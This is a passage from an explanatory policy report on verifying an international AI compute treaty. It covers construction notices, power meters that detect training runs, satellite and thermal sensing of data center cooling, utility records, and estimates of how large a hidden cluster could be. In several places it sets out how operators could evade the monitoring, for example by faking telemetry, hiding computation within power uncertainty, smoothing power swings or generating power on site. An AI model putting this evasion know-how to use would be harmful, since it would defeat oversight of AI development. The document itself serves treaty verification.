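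Developers may also object to the delay. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a three-month delay costs a 100-megawatt American data center about $178 million over its life. If a treaty copied the nuclear rule that full plans are due 180 days before construction, it could cost fast builders much more. A treaty does not need that rule, because the notice would only inform the other parties and the company could keep building without waiting for an answer.

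Some planned data centers are never built. Companies sometimes file speculative or duplicate requests for power, and people in the industry told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that two-thirds of data center requests "vanish" when developers have to pay. Counting only paid applications would remove most of these requests, and notices could lapse after a year without construction. A government might still announce dozens of false projects to hide a real one, but checking them would be affordable. At $3,000 an image, photographing 50 sites four times a year would cost $600,000.

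Converted buildings are the biggest gap. xAI installed Colossus in a former appliance factory and, by its own account, had it running in 122 days. A project like that needs little or no ground clearing, and it can use on-site turbines instead of waiting for a grid connection. A rule requiring notice 90 days before chips arrive would still apply, and large new turbines or cooling units would be visible outside. The Federation acknowledges that smaller conversions may look like any other warehouse. If their owners didn't give notice, other countries would have to rely on chip records, informants or intelligence to find them.

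### An example: a 500-megawatt campus

Suppose an American company plans a campus with 500 megawatts of computing equipment, and a treaty with the rules suggested above takes effect on January 1, 2027. The company and all the dates are invented. The schedule is based on the 30 months that Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate for a grid-powered American site, although a campus this large might take longer.

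| Date | Event | What the government must send |
|---|---|---|
| January 15, 2027 | Company pays for a grid application | First notice, by February 14 |
| March 1, 2027 | Board approves the project, with first power due in September 2029 | Nothing new |
| September 1, 2027 | Company files building plans | Floor plans, by October 1 |
| November 15, 2027 | Crews clear the ground | Nothing new; satellites can confirm the date |
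| May 1, 2028 | Company decides to add gas turbines and start six months early | Change notice, by May 31 |
| November 1, 2028 | Chips are 90 days away | As-built drawings, by this date |
| January 30, 2029 | First chips arrive | Entry in the chip register |
| March 1, 2029 | First power | Regular updates from then on |

The first notice would have to give a wide range for the campus's computing capacity. 500 megawatts would support about 700,000 H100-equivalents with chips as efficient as those in Omaha's newest building, or 2.5 million with the efficiency that Epoch AI projects for the fifth building. The company could narrow the range in its May 2028 change notice if it had chosen its chips by then.

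Other countries would hear about the campus just over two years before first power. A rule like the 1976 version of Code 3.1, requiring notice 180 days before the first chips, would have let the government wait until August 3, 2028, nearly 18 months after February 14, 2027. By August 2028 the walls would probably be up, and inspectors would have missed their chance to see what lay under the floors.

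If the government sent no notice, another country might still spot the ground clearing in November 2027, most likely because a local news story or an informant had pointed it to the area. The notice would then be nine months overdue, and the other country would have about 15 months to demand an explanation before first power.

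## What power meters at a declared site can show

Once a campus like this one is running, power readings can give inspectors some indication of what its chips are doing, because every operation uses energy and a large training run uses it in a recognizable pattern. Inspectors need to know how much computation the site performed if the treaty limits FLOP, and whether that computation was training if the treaty permits the site to do only inference. Meters look considerably more useful for identifying training than for measuring the amount of computation.

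### Why inspectors want their own meter

AI chips already report their power draw, temperature and clock speed to the software that runs them. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used such readings to distinguish training from other work across 152 workloads. But the operator controls that software and, as Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) point out in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, could invent the readings or replay those from a permitted job while running a forbidden one. Gargiulo and Kulp prefer a probe that the inspectors own and clamp around a power cable. Baker and colleagues add that inspectors could fit such sensors in existing data centers, and that the sensors' designers could prioritize security, which chip designers often don't.

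Even an honest operator's readings may be unsuitable. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150-megawatt Meta site with 83,000 of NVIDIA's GB200 chips. The power supplies in its racks consistently overstate their power draw. They report one-second averages, which Meta logs every few seconds. This is too slow to show the pattern of training, though it is good enough for managing the site's power.

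A very fast meter can reveal more than inspectors need. Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies in which researchers recovered the design and parameters of AI models from physical signals such as power and magnetic fields. A slower meter on the supply to a rack or a whole building would presumably reveal much less, so companies might accept it more readily.

### How much computation ran

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, start from a simple equation:

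power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

Overhead is the power that goes to everything except computation, such as cooling and keeping an idle chip switched on. Even after subtracting it, inspectors can't calculate the exact amount of work from the remaining power, because the energy per operation varies with the length of the numbers, their values, where the chip stores them and the voltage. On NVIDIA's A100, the H100's predecessor, a 16-bit operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Most of that range came from the values, which determine how many transistors switch.

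Suppose a meter shows 300 watts and the overhead is 80 watts. The remaining 220 watts could mean either of these:

220 ÷ (2.19 × 10⁻¹²) ≈ 1.0 × 10¹⁴ operations a second

220 ÷ (1.10 × 10⁻¹²) ≈ 2.0 × 10¹⁴ operations a second

The same reading is therefore consistent with twice as much work. The overhead is also uncertain, since Kimpson and colleagues put it between 60 and 101 watts for one A100. Metering for longer doesn't remove the ambiguity, because different amounts of work can use the same total energy over a month.

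Their measure of this ambiguity is β (beta), the largest undeclared computation that a power record cannot exclude, as a share of the machine's declared capacity. A β of 0.5 means that undeclared work equal to half of that capacity could go unnoticed. Two limits apply to this work. It has to fit within the unexplained energy, and it has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. β is the smaller of the two:

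energy limit = h × (r₂ − r₁) ÷ r₀ + b

time limit = (1 − h) × g

Here h is the share of capacity that the declared work uses, r₁ and r₂ are the lowest and highest energy per declared operation, and r₀ is the lowest energy per undeclared operation. The term b allows for uncertain overhead, and g is how much faster the undeclared operations could run. The A100 measurements and the chip's published speeds give the worst case when the declared work uses 42% of capacity:

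energy limit = 0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 + 0.26 ≈ 1.16

time limit = (1 − 0.42) × 2 = 1.16

So β is 1.16. It can exceed 1 because the declared work used 16-bit numbers, and the A100, like the H100, runs twice as fast at 8 bits.

This worst case assumes that every uncertain quantity takes its least favorable value at once, which may be impossible on a real chip. In a test, Kimpson and colleagues got undeclared work worth 0.41 of the machine's capacity past the power check. The true worst case for this chip is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16, and even the lower figure is a large amount of undeclared work.

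More information helps. Each row of the table keeps the knowledge in the rows above it.

| What inspectors know | β |
|---|---|
| Power draw, and the number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| Energy the declared work needs, from running it again on their own chips | 0.34 |
| Undeclared work costs at least as much energy as the AI work measured in the study | 0.071 |
| The chip was in use throughout, so its overhead was that of a working chip | 0.059 |

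The last figure will be hard to achieve. Rerunning the declared work helps only if inspectors also know the chip's clock speed and voltage, and nobody has a deployable way to check those independently. Without such a check, β stays at about 1. The third row depends on measurements of two configurations of a single AI model. Kimpson and colleagues also read the energy from the chip's own counter, not an outside meter, and they don't offer a version of β for a site with many chips.

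If the figures carried over to the earlier cluster of 10,000 H100s, a β of 0.41 would allow an undeclared training run of 10²⁴ FLOP every three days. At 0.059, such a run would take about 20 days. Even this best case would allow far too much undeclared computing for inspectors to enforce the ceiling that Scher and colleagues propose. It would be more useful for a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, which undeclared work at that rate would take more than five years to reach. Baker and colleagues similarly expect outside sensors to suit agreements that can tolerate a fairly small share of undeclared computing.

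### The rhythm of training

In synchronous training, the usual method for large models, all the chips regularly stop calculating to combine their results. A chip draws close to its maximum power while calculating, but its draw can fall nearly to idle while it exchanges results. Because thousands of chips do this in step, the whole site's power draw rises and falls, typically about once a second. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) puts the swing for 100,000 H100s at about 67 megawatts.

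Engineers studied this rhythm because it can damage power grids. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, reports measurements of it from a large working cluster. Most of the variation was between 0.2 and 3 cycles a second, close to frequencies at which turbine shafts and long transmission lines can resonate. Inference requests start and finish at different times, so they normally have no shared rhythm. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) likewise reports that inference does not create similar patterns.

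Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, built a detector for this rhythm. The difficulty is that the beat drifts. One overheated chip or a congested cable can slow the entire run for minutes or hours, so a search for a single fixed frequency soon loses it. Their detector follows the beat as it moves, using a method from sonar:

1. It divides five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each.
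2. In each frame, it measures how strongly the power varies at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second, compared with the typical level in that frame.
3. It finds the path through the frames, with one frequency per frame, that has the strongest total signal after a penalty for each change of frequency.
4. It divides that total by the number of frames and raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold.

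Random variation can produce a strong signal in one frame, but the signal rarely stays near the same frequency in the next. In one example without a large training run, the best path scored 0.73, below the threshold of about 0.91.

In simulation, the detector found at least 96% of undisguised training runs in five-minute windows, with false alarms in 1% of windows without a large run. It found 96% under the strongest frequency drift tested and every run under moderate drift. A simpler test for a fixed frequency found 98% of steady runs but only 23% of runs with moderate drift.

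A basic meter is enough if it takes a reading at least twice a second and averages over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, the detection rate fell to 33%. Averaging over a full second was just as bad, because the high and low parts of each cycle cancel out. The rack readings that Meta logs would therefore be useless for this purpose, even if inspectors trusted them. Meters that filter out rapid changes before taking a reading would need to sample about 3.4 times a second.

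At a false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute window, an honest site would set off about three alarms a day, because a day contains 288 windows. Inspectors would do better to combine the windows. Kimpson and colleagues tested a rule that adds up the evidence over a day, and it raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large run. At that rate, 100 honest sites would cause about one inquiry a week. An operator who knows how the detector works can lower the chance of detection, but only by giving up a lot of computation.

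### What could go wrong at a real site

All of these results come from simulated data. The model of training power uses published measurements, but its creators could not test it against records from whole data centers because companies keep those secret. The model of inference has weaker support, since Kimpson and colleagues built it themselves and have not compared it with real readings. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* noted that no published study gave false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use. Some have since been published, but the rate at a real site could be quite different. Inspectors would have to set the threshold using readings from that site, taken when they were sure no large training run was under way.

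Some honest training runs may also be too slow for the detector. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* gives a range of one to ten seconds per training step. Steps longer than about 3.3 seconds fall below the frequencies that the detector searches. Inspectors could extend the search to lower frequencies, but they would need longer frames.

Other loads can have a similar rhythm. A scientific program may repeat the same calculation every second, and so may a finished model processing a large batch of documents. The A100's power controls produced a regular rhythm of 0.31 to 0.45 cycles a second when the load varied. Inspectors could keep a list of known rhythms for each site, as astronomers do for instruments that search for gravitational waves. Permitted training is a harder problem. If a treaty allows small runs or minor changes to existing models, these have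 a rhythm too, and inspectors cannot tell from the detector how large a run is.

Companies also have good reasons to smooth out swings in power use, and Ardestani and colleagues describe Meta doing so to protect the grid and its own equipment. Smoothing weakens the signal even when nobody is trying to hide anything. A treaty would need to specify how much smoothing a monitored site may use and where the meter should go.

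The detector does not cover asynchronous training, in which groups of chips continue without waiting for one another. In 2025 Choukse and colleagues wrote that such methods avoided the power swings but lost some accuracy. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) has since reported results comparable to those of standard training at various model sizes. Chips within each group may still work in step, so meters on smaller parts of a site might detect the resulting power swings, but Kimpson and colleagues did not test this. Their simulation also leaves out reinforcement learning, which is largely inference and may not produce a clear, regular pattern in power use.

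### Meters closer to the chips

Gargiulo and Kulp made 930 five-second recordings of the power drawn by one NVIDIA H200 chip as it ran 17 AI models and 25 other workloads. Their software distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, including on models that were new to it. The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in power when the chip updated the model's parameters.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a different approach, also on one H200. Inspectors would record the electric current while the chip did its declared work and later flag anything that looked different, so they would not need examples of every forbidden job. The system detected all 188 episodes of undeclared training, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

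However, when Kimpson used recordings of only a few minutes from a single day, the system flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. The recordings have to include every kind of declared work, and inspectors must be certain that no training took place during the recording. This was manageable for one small model with 168 million parameters. A company that serves dozens of models and updates them often would constantly need new recordings.

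False alarms also add up quickly. One every 8.8 hours is tolerable for a single chip, but at that rate a cluster of 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 a day. A single false alarm is not enough to establish the rate, and averaging over many chips might reduce it, but inspectors could not simply put a probe on every chip and investigate each alarm. They could run building or rack meters continuously and move a few probes among randomly chosen chips.

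An alarm from Kimpson's system means only that the chip did something undeclared. He compares it to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which leads to an inquiry but is not yet a finding of guilt. The company might have forgotten to report a new version of a model. Inspectors would ask for an explanation, compare it with the operator's logs, and if necessary have the company run the job again while they watched the meter.

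## What power and cooling reveal from outside

The meters described in the previous section require the host's permission. A government without inspectors at a site has to observe it from outside the fence or from orbit. Waste heat makes this easier, because nearly all the electricity that chips use becomes heat. A site whose computing equipment draws 100 megawatts has to remove about 100 megawatts of heat for as long as the machines run.

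That heat is hard to use for anything else. *Recasting AI Data Centers as Engines for Carbon Removal* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as continuous and "low-grade", meaning only moderately warm, and studies whether heat pumps could make it useful for capturing carbon dioxide. Most operators release it outdoors, usually with large fans. The electricity typically arrives through a substation, which lowers the grid's voltage. The fans and substation tend to stand in the open, and because the heat going out roughly equals the power coming in, an analyst can estimate a site's power from either.

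### From a news story to a chip count

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the group usually first learns of possible sites from company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media. For example, its analysts read that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi. They searched satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land, found some large buildings, and recognized the design from an Amazon site in Indiana.

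Analysts can then date the land clearing and roof construction with free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites, which are coarse but frequent. To count fans, they need images with pixels of 30 centimeters or less. They look for three things together: a substation, a row of backup generators along the building, and cooling units, which appear as boxes with round fans on top. The Federation of American Scientists notes that a warehouse of the same size would instead have trucks and loading areas around its edges.

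Permits provide some of the information that the images don't show. Diesel generators pollute, so American data centers normally need an air quality permit, which lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. The generators' total capacity often matches the site's peak power, although this is becoming less reliable at the largest sites.

Epoch AI then estimates power from the cooling. It fitted a model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, so the type of unit, its floor area and the number and diameter of its fans give a likely capacity. Two formulas follow:

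power for computing equipment = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

power for the whole site = power for computing equipment × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from lights and power supplies. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a site's total power to the power used by its computing equipment. Epoch AI usually assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for others.

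The last step is to turn power into chips:

number of chips = power for computing equipment ÷ (rated power of one chip × overhead)

This second overhead covers the other parts of the servers and the network. For most chips not made by NVIDIA, it is 1.74. A site with 100 megawatts of computing equipment and chips rated at 1,000 watts would therefore have about 57,500 of them:

100,000,000 ÷ (1,000 × 1.74) ≈ 57,500

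Sometimes the company has said which chips it uses. Otherwise, Epoch AI infers the type from the chips the owner was acquiring about three months before the building opened.

### How far off the estimates can be

Where possible, analysts compare several estimates. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Epoch AI had six, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and settled on 147. In the two cases where it learned a site's true cooling capacity, its model was almost exactly right. In others, the model's power estimates were between 77% and 118% of a reference figure. Epoch AI had tuned the model to the same reference data, so this comparison somewhat overstates its accuracy. More generally, Epoch AI judges that 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. That is accurate enough to expose a government that declares only half of a site's power, but not one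 that leaves out a fifth.

An accurate estimate of cooling capacity can still overstate how much computing equipment a building holds. One building at Omaha has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each, from which the model calculated 210.5 megawatts of cooling. A permit gave almost exactly the same capacity. Yet Epoch AI puts the computing equipment in each Omaha building at only 79 megawatts. The rest may be spare capacity, or the towers may serve more than one building. Even when a permit confirms the towers' capacity, analysts still have to work out how much of it the chips need.

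Larger errors come from mistaking one type of cooling for another. When Epoch AI applied its cooling-tower formula to Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, it got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The cooling units turned out to be air-cooled condensers. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans outside, but it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips draw more power in the same space.

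Estimates of computing capacity are even less certain, because they also depend on the type of chip. According to Epoch AI's latest figures, the largest known site by power is Amazon's in New Carlisle, Indiana, with 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment and 818,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 2 in Memphis has less power, at 946 megawatts, but 1,112,000 H100-equivalents. An analyst who guessed the wrong chips could easily rank the two sites' computing capacity in the wrong order. These totals also combine buildings up to about 10 kilometers apart, whether or not a network joins them, so they don't give the size of a single cluster.

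The method's coverage has grown quickly. Koopmanschap and Barten, citing Epoch AI's figures from 2025, put it at 15% of the world's AI chips. On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that it covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The dataset has 96 sites with 15.1 gigawatts of computing equipment. The rest of the world's capacity is not necessarily hidden, since Epoch AI concentrates on large sites and on the United States, and has not yet listed many centers below 100 megawatts. The 46% figure also doesn't measure what satellites can find unaided, because most of these sites had already appeared in the news or in a permit file, and their owners were seldom trying to keep them secret.

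### Telling whether a building is running

A finished building may stand empty for months while its owner waits for chips, but spinning fans are one sign that it is in use. A satellite camera records different colors at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan blade leaves colored streaks in the image. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain*, a directory entry for a site in Utah, treats these streaks, together with cars parked at the entrances, as strong evidence that two buildings were operating.

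Analysts used the same clues in China, where they had fewer documents. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a campus in Inner Mongolia from October 2023. In March 2026, water vapor was visible above some of the cooling towers at Building 1. Building 4 had towers but no vapor, and a crane still stood over it, so Epoch AI did not count it. By May, Building 4's fans were turning and there were cars out front. A third building was running by August, which brought the estimate to 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 megawatts.

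AI chips pack more power into a building than ordinary servers do, so they need more cooling. Cooling can therefore help distinguish AI data centers from others, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers satellites unlikely to do. One part of the Horinger campus, for example, has much less cooling than Epoch AI would expect for AI. But cooling alone would not have been enough to show what Horinger's servers are for. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) relies on Huawei's own documents for the evidence that they are mainly for training and running large models.

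Ordinary images can also fail to show whether a building is operating. In March 2026, four of the eight buildings at Abilene had roofs and a substation that looked complete, but Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) could not confirm that they were operating, so it credited the site with 421 megawatts of computing equipment. The current figure is 824 megawatts, so nearly half of the site's present capacity was in doubt in March.

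### What thermal satellites add

Thermal cameras are better suited to that question because warm surfaces give off infrared radiation day and night. The sharpest commercial thermal images come from the British company SatVu. Its HotSat-2 satellite, launched on March 30, 2026, produces images with pixels 3.5 meters across. SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026) reported the start of commercial service in June, and the reseller UP42's catalog page, *SatVu*, shows a HotSat-2 image of a data center in Abilene.

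The best public example is a thermal image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, which SatVu (2025) released in December 2025. It shows rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards separately, and the company says it makes clear which parts of the site were working and which were dormant. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* adds that an earlier satellite, HotSat-1, probably took the image in 2023, before it failed. SatVu did not name the mine, but Rockdale has a well-known one that uses 700 megawatts.

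SatVu sells these thermal images, so its interpretation would be more convincing if the bitcoin mine's own power records supported it. Heat alone also doesn't distinguish a bitcoin mine from an AI data center, since both give off the same kind. A treaty body could use such images to check when a declared building started up, or whether a supposedly idle one was cold.

Thermal satellite images would be much less useful for finding unknown sites than for monitoring declared ones. One scene covers 16 square kilometers, according to SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026), so photographing Nebraska once would take about 12,500 scenes.

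The images also do not measure heat output directly. HotSat-2 works in the mid-wave infrared. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) explains that sensors that measure the absolute temperature of the sea compare two longer wavelengths to correct for water vapor in the air. On land, too, it is probably safer to compare a warm chiller with a cold one in the same image than to estimate either one's heat output in megawatts.

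Coarser satellites probably cannot find a data center by the warmth of the surrounding land. An earlier study reported average warming of about 2 °C, reaching as far as 10 kilometers, which would have made free images enough for a search. But *New Study Challenges Data Heat Island Claims Around Hyperscale Data Centres* (Harper, 2026) summarizes a newer study that followed 12 data centers near Tokyo through 13 years of thermal images and found almost no such warming. At night, when waste heat should be easiest to see, the change directly over the buildings was negligible, and the warming across whole clusters of sites stayed below 0.3 °C. By day, the sites were about 2 °C cooler than before because their roofs reflect more sunlight than fields do. Warming on the scale the earlier study reported would have required 6 to 43 times as much heat as the buildings can release.

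In dry and continental climates, the study found night-time warming, but it began during construction, before any servers were running. Warehouses have the same effect. This casts some doubt on evidence such as Friedland (2025), which found an Atlanta data center visibly warmer than its surroundings in an image from the American satellite Landsat 8. A single image cannot show whether the heat comes from the servers or from a large roof in the sun. A thermal search therefore needs images detailed enough to show the cooling equipment itself.

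### What is visible at each size

Everything so far concerns large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten asked how well the same signs would work at smaller ones if nobody tried to hide them. They count roughly one kilowatt per H100-equivalent.

| H100-equivalents | Steady power | Cooling | How it looks from above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Large arrays of cooling towers or chillers | Hard to mistake for an ordinary building |
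| 10,000 | 10 MW | Tall cooling towers on the ground, or a large chiller plant | Unusual for such a small building |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Like a hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Like a shipping container with air conditioning |

The change between 10,000 and 1,000 H100-equivalents occurs because large cooling towers only pay for themselves above 5 to 10 megawatts, so smaller sites use the same equipment as other businesses. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A large array of towers beside a hall of 2,000 square meters should therefore stand out. Central chillers cool only 3% of commercial buildings, but those buildings contain 19% of commercial floor space. Packaged air-conditioning units, the kind that a site with 100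 H100-equivalents would need, are on 43% of commercial buildings.

The United States has nearly six million commercial buildings, so the 3% with a cooling tower still number well over 100,000. Most of those towers are presumably small rooftop models, so an analyst has to judge the size of a site's tower array as well as its presence.

The main test of all this is a program that Joshua Clymer wrote in 2025 to recognize data centers in satellite images. By Koopmanschap and Barten's account, it found every test site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size, which had 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts. Four sites are very few. A program that could find half of all small data centers would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time:

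0.5⁴ ≈ 6%

The sample also had nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the real limit could be 4 megawatts as easily as 10. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure rests on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

The rate of false alarms would matter just as much in a search of a whole country. If a program wrongly flagged one commercial building in 1,000, it would produce nearly 6,000 false leads in the United States alone. Inspectors could not visit them all, though they could rule out many by checking business records or buying sharper images.

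Aircraft and drones can take sharper images than satellites, and from an angle, which helps to identify equipment on walls and under overhangs. But like satellites, they can capture only the outside of a building, and a government can close its airspace to them.

### Electricity records

A data center's electricity use stays high and fairly flat day and night, while most commercial buildings use far more by day. Utility records can therefore draw attention to a site that looks ordinary from above.

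A steady electrical load would also draw attention to many other businesses. Koopmanschap and Barten list cryptocurrency mines, smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants and large hospital and university campuses among those with a steady load of about 10 megawatts. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each. At 1 megawatt, the list includes hotels, supermarkets, cold-storage warehouses and telephone exchanges. A 100-kilowatt site is one of millions of mid-size electricity customers.

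A 2023 estimate puts the number of data centers worldwide at 335 to 1,325 above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 100 kilowatts. The first range is probably too low, because the estimate left out some corporate and Chinese sites.

Koopmanschap and Barten suggest combining electricity records with images, arguing that the two are independent and each can catch what the other misses. They are not fully independent, because a cold-storage warehouse has both a flat load and a row of chillers and would resemble a data center in both. The combination should work better for a factory whose cooling looks wrong or an office building that uses an unusual amount of electricity at night.

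For declared sites, inspectors can compare the utility's records with the declared capacity. Data centers typically draw 60% to 80% of their capacity on average, according to Epoch AI, so a bill well below the declared capacity is normal. But a site cannot use more power than it has equipment for. If a government declared 60 megawatts and the utility delivered 90, the declaration would be wrong. As with grid applications, this evidence is weaker where the government owns the utility.

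An owner can also avoid the utility by generating power on site. Grid records then show little or no electricity use, and Koopmanschap and Barten warn that policies encouraging data centers to bring their own power could make this look normal. But gas turbines need fuel, and they have visible exhaust stacks and large air inlets, which is how the extra turbines at Colossus were discovered. They also add heat. A turbine that turns 40% of its fuel's energy into electricity burns 250 megawatts of gas to produce 100, and all 250 end up as heat at the site. On-site power at a large data center probably makes grid records useless but images more informative.

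Announcements of data centers with their own power plants are no more reliable than those of other data centers. According to Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*, Fermi America describes its Project Matador as under construction, although satellite images showed no noticeable building work for months.

### More computing behind the same 10 megawatts

Cooling towers and utility meters reflect a site's power use, so better chips make a 10-megawatt site more capable but no easier to find. Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents for 10 megawatts assumes the site uses H100s. The same power supports about 4,800 H100-equivalents with the Huawei chips at Horinger and about 11,400 with the chips at Eagle Mountain, where Epoch AI estimates 151,000 on 133 megawatts.

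A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents drawing 10 megawatts and running at half its rated speed would need nearly eight months for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Chips as efficient as those projected for Omaha's fifth building could finish the run in about 47 days on the same power.

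## How large an undeclared facility could stay unfound

The size limits in the previous section apply to buildings that nobody has tried to hide. Some undeclared facilities would fit that description, because a university might not realize that its three servers count as a covered cluster, or a ministry might forget a contractor's machines. But a government could also leave a site off its register on purpose and try to hide it from other countries.

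Scher and colleagues separate two problems. Each government has to find the clusters that its own companies and citizens failed to report, using reporting laws, sales records and the police. Other countries then need to know that the government reported everything it found. An overlooked cluster does little harm, since its owner was probably not planning a forbidden training run and the government will want to know about it.

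Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips, and warn that this suspicion could undermine the whole agreement. It could do so even if neither country had hidden anything. In November 2025, the researchers thought that large secret state-run AI sites probably did not exist yet, but that this might change as governments recognized what was at stake.

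### Counting the missing chips

One way to limit the possible size of a hidden site is to count chips instead of looking for buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch AI's 2025 figures, in which manufacturers had produced 20.2 million frontier AI chips and analysts could trace 15.7 million of them to the companies that owned them:

20.2 million − 15.7 million = 4.5 million

About 1.12 million of the remaining chips are attributed to China. Another 3.36 million belong to small known companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of this remainder too, which would leave around a million chips unaccounted for. They take that as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

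The limit is very loose. A cluster of a million H100s would need about a gigawatt of power, roughly as much as the largest site Epoch AI knows of, and could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in 17 minutes. It would be extremely hard to hide, and the missing chips are far more likely to be scattered among many ordinary owners.

The limit can also be too low, because a chip with a known owner may still be in an unknown place. If a government obtained 1% of the traced chips from companies it controlled, it would have 157,000, and none would be counted among the missing million. Sales records may also still list smuggled chips under the original buyer. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

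The count is also out of date. Epoch AI's estimate of December 2026, described in the previous section, covers sites with 15.1 gigawatts of computing equipment and 46% of the world's AI computing capacity. At roughly one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, those sites would have about 15 million H100-equivalents, which gives a world total of

15 million ÷ 0.46 ≈ 33 million

Epoch AI puts its coverage at between 30% and 79%, so this total could be anywhere from 19 million to 50 million. If investigators could not account for one chip in 20, as in the older count, about 1.6 million H100-equivalents would now be missing. This is only an extrapolation, because the share of chips that investigators can trace may have changed.

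The missing stock would stop growing if a treaty tracked every new chip from the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that inspectors would then need to search for hidden chips only once, when a country joined. The hidden chips would also age, and most AI chips stay in use for only a few years. But better algorithms would let the same chips do more. If the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, then two years from now 10,000 hidden chips could do what would take 90,000 today.

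### Two views of the largest hidden site

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Scher and colleagues sound more confident about sites of that size. The training times in the table assume 8-bit numbers and chips running at half their rated speed.

| H100-equivalents | Scher and colleagues | Koopmanschap and Barten | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
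|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Hard to hide | Difficult to conceal, but not impossible | 2.8 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | Intelligence services can probably find it | Mostly detectable unless someone hides it | 1.2 days | 4 months |
| 1,000 | Unclear | Much harder to find, even if nobody hides it | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100 | May be quite difficult to find | Looks like ordinary equipment from outside | 4 months | 32 years |

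Much of the disagreement comes from asking different questions. Scher and colleagues ask what intelligence services could probably find, while Koopmanschap and Barten use public research to ask what anyone could rule out with full confidence if a government were trying to hide a facility. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that their range for concealed sites is very uncertain. Scher and colleagues concede that moving chips into declared sites may not provide enough assurance if a country undermines its own count.

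*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, which Scher also co-wrote, expresses less confidence in detection than the draft treaty does. It argues that data centers of concern may not be detectable with high reliability, so a treaty should track chips rather than buildings. It adds that many existing data centers have enough power for a forbidden cluster, so such a cluster would not always need a new building or power line. Baker and colleagues likewise expect inspections and images to be less effective against sites with strong operational security, including any under water.

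Koopmanschap and Barten ask whether inspectors could rule out a hidden site, which is the more relevant question for rivals deciding whether to trust each other. Inspectors who can't rule out a hidden site of 50,000 H100-equivalents may still be likely to find one. Neither team tested its view on a data center that someone was trying to hide, so the probability of finding one is largely guesswork.

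An undeclared site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could pass the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP within two days of starting training. To enforce a halt, other countries would therefore have to find the site during construction or notice the chips on their way there. If the limit were 10²⁶ FLOP, they would have about four more months.

### Suppliers, staff and informants

When a building looks ordinary from outside, most of the evidence has to come from paperwork and people. Scher and colleagues propose collecting several years of sales records from chip makers and from server companies such as Dell and Lenovo. They argue that even a classified government program probably bought its chips through traceable channels at some point. Foreign inspectors could check samples of these records instead of receiving all of them. Baker and colleagues add that the makers of the many other specialized components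 in data centers may also know about a hidden site.

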